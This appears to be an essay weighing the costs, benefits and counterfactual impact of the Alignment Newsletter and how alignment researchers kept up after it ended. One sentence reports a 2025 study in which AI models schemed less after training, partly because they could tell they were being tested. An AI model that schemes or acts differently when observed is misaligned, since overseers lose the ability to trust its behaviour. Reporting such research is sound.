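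The calculation also omits any benefit to newcomers or to the reputations of Shah, CHAI and the field.

Some costs are missing too, such as the pay that CHAI offered contributors from September 2019. Any errors would also have wasted readers' time. If a misleading summary wasted two hours for each of 20 researchers, the total would equal Shah's extra hours on four or five issues. A false belief that many researchers shared could do far more harm, but it would be harder to detect.

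### Shah's verdict

Shah's best guess in 2019 was that the newsletter was worth producing, based mainly on the thanks he received. He also thought there was a "non-negligible chance" that he would change his mind if he understood what each group of readers was getting from it.

Two years later, his verdict was the same and he was just as uncertain about it. The newsletter had many more subscribers, but he could infer little from that about how much technical researchers gained from it.

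His verdict is reasonable given the break-even figures. If most of the field was reading the newsletter and had no good alternative, it had to save each reader only a few minutes to break even, which is a low bar. But if only half of researchers opened the emails and other sources would have given them most of the same information, it would have had to save each reader about 20 to 50 minutes per issue compared with having nothing to read, and would probably have needed its other benefits to justify the time.

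### What happened when it stopped

The newsletter's end in July 2022 was a natural experiment, a change that can be studied like a deliberate experiment because it happened for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Shah stopped because he was busy and tired of writing it, not simply because better alternatives existed. If alignment researchers depended on the newsletter, they should have found it harder to keep up with new work afterwards.

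Demand may already have been weakening. Shah had just over 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, so the list had grown by only about three a week since April 2021, down from about 15 a week before that. But he was also publishing less, which gave people fewer occasions to recommend the newsletter.

The newsletter also ended gradually. It had only three issues in 2022, and regular readers had lost most of it by February. A survey of people doing alignment research opened in March, during the longest gap between issues, and received 22 responses. Many respondents felt there were too many papers and posts to read and saw value in tools that would summarise alignment research. One ignored most of the Alignment Forum and followed a few people they knew. These answers suggest that researchers still wanted summaries, but they might have said the same when Shah was writing every week.

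### The successors

In *Newsletter for Alignment Research* (October 2022), the AI safety group Apart Research argued that existing resources either favoured particular topics or had not kept up to date over the past year. It had spent seven weeks publishing the ML Safety Updates as videos of four to six minutes, and was now adding a podcast and an email version. Apart was promoting its own series, so it had a reason to find other resources lacking, but the Alignment Newsletter published only three issues that year, which supports Apart's claim.

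The new series was closer to Shah's early "advertisements" than to the explanations he was writing by 2021. Its issue of 20 October devotes several paragraphs to Katja Grace's arguments against the usual case for AI risk, but describes most other research in a single sentence. Apart published at least 27 issues of its newsletter.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, was also reviewing papers about once a week by October 2022. *Newsletters*, Multicore and Shah's index page on LessWrong, lists his first roundup with 122 points from readers' votes and issue 102 of the Alignment Newsletter with 38. The votes suggest that people welcomed a new source of summaries, but they don't show that Pope's was better, because the site's readership changed between the two posts and many of Shah's readers read the newsletter by email.

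In a 2023 discussion, a commenter complained that alignment newsletters hadn't survived, and mentioned Shah's brief attempt to revive his own. The commenter thought LessWrong could hire part-time staff to produce one, and that they wouldn't need Shah's ability. Another person disagreed, saying that good summaries are really hard to write and that having interesting opinions about the papers is even harder.

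The newsletter's counterfactual impact depends largely on whether producing it required rare skills. If a competent part-time editor could have done the job, somebody would probably have filled the gap before long, and Shah's own contribution was mostly to start early. Otherwise, the field would have gone without such a newsletter for years. The successors fit the second view somewhat better. Several people began producing summaries within months, but none of those series combined Shah's range with his detailed explanations and opinions, though they may not have been trying to.

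Potential successors also had little reason to begin at once, because Shah had told readers he intended to continue. Apart listed a similar risk for its own project, which was that it might stop publishing and people would be put off starting a replacement because the series had once existed. It promised to announce any closure and ask others to take over. Shah's newsletter may likewise have discouraged competitors while it was running, in which case the field would have had more alternatives without it.

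### How people keep up in 2025 and 2026

People following the field now have many more sources. *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc* (Robertson and Elverlin, 2025) announced a page on AISafety.com that recommends sources. According to the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post, the page covers eight formats, including blogs, newsletters, podcasts and YouTube channels. A commenter on LessWrong suggested four more newsletters and three more podcasts.

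Some of these sources do part of the work Shah used to do. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a newsletter listed in the Reletter directory, picks a paper of the month and adds other research highlights. For September 2025, it chose a study of a training method that made AI models scheme much less often, though partly because the models could tell they were being tested. The newsletter's selections and short explanations resemble Shah's highlights, but they come out monthly.

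Readers can also search the literature directly with tools such as The Guardrail, a free tracker of new safety preprints listed on EA Forum's *AI safety resources and materials*. In September 2026, someone asked on the same page where to send newcomers who want to get involved, so the choice still isn't obvious despite the growth in resources.

These lists show what is available, which may be quite different from what alignment researchers read. They may rely mainly on colleagues and social media, as many did in 2022. To find out, someone could run a new version of Filan's survey and ask people where they first heard about the last five papers that affected their work.

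### Why the end is a weak test

Comparing the field before and after the last issue in July 2022 would not isolate the newsletter's effect, because too much else changed in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after that issue. Language models soon became the subject of much alignment research and gave researchers a quick way to summarise papers. The field also kept growing. 80,000 Hours estimated that the equivalent of about 400 people worked on AI safety full-time, at least twice Shah's guess for 2019, although the two estimates may not count the same kinds of work.

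These changes could bias the comparison in either direction. The growth in research would have made it harder to keep up even if Shah had continued, so the comparison could exaggerate the effect of losing the newsletter. Automatic summaries would have made keeping up easier, which could hide a real loss.

MIRI's newsletter, another possible substitute, stopped at the same time. When Stewart, of MIRI's communications team, relaunched it in April 2024, he said it had been on hiatus since July 2022. If people struggled to follow MIRI's work during those 21 months, the absence of either newsletter could be the cause. The relaunched version was unlikely to replace Shah's coverage of the whole field because it was mainly about MIRI itself, which by then had made public communication and policy its top priority.

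Even a clear result from 2022 wouldn't show how much the newsletter mattered in 2018. The forum was new then, there was no ML Safety Newsletter, and researchers had fewer people to ask. The newsletter could have started out very hard to replace and become fairly easy to replace by its last year.

Comparing research areas would remove some of these problems. If the newsletter helped researchers learn about each other's work, its end should have reduced that learning more in the areas Shah covered well. As an invented example, suppose that among alignment researchers' citations to work in well-covered areas, the share from researchers in other subfields fell from 30% to 24%, while in the remaining areas it fell from 30% to 27%. The newsletter's end might account for the extra fall of 3 percentage points in the well-covered areas. But language models didn't affect every area equally, and that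 could produce the same pattern.

Shah's backlog of more than 100 articles in August 2019 offers a more promising comparison. He presumably never summarised some of them because he was busy, even though they were as good as others he did summarise. An investigator with his records could match these with similar articles he summarised, and check whether alignment researchers later cited or discussed the summarised ones more often. Shah may have summarised the best articles first, so the matching would need to account for his priorities. But all the articles would come from the same few months, before ChatGPT and while the newsletter was still running.
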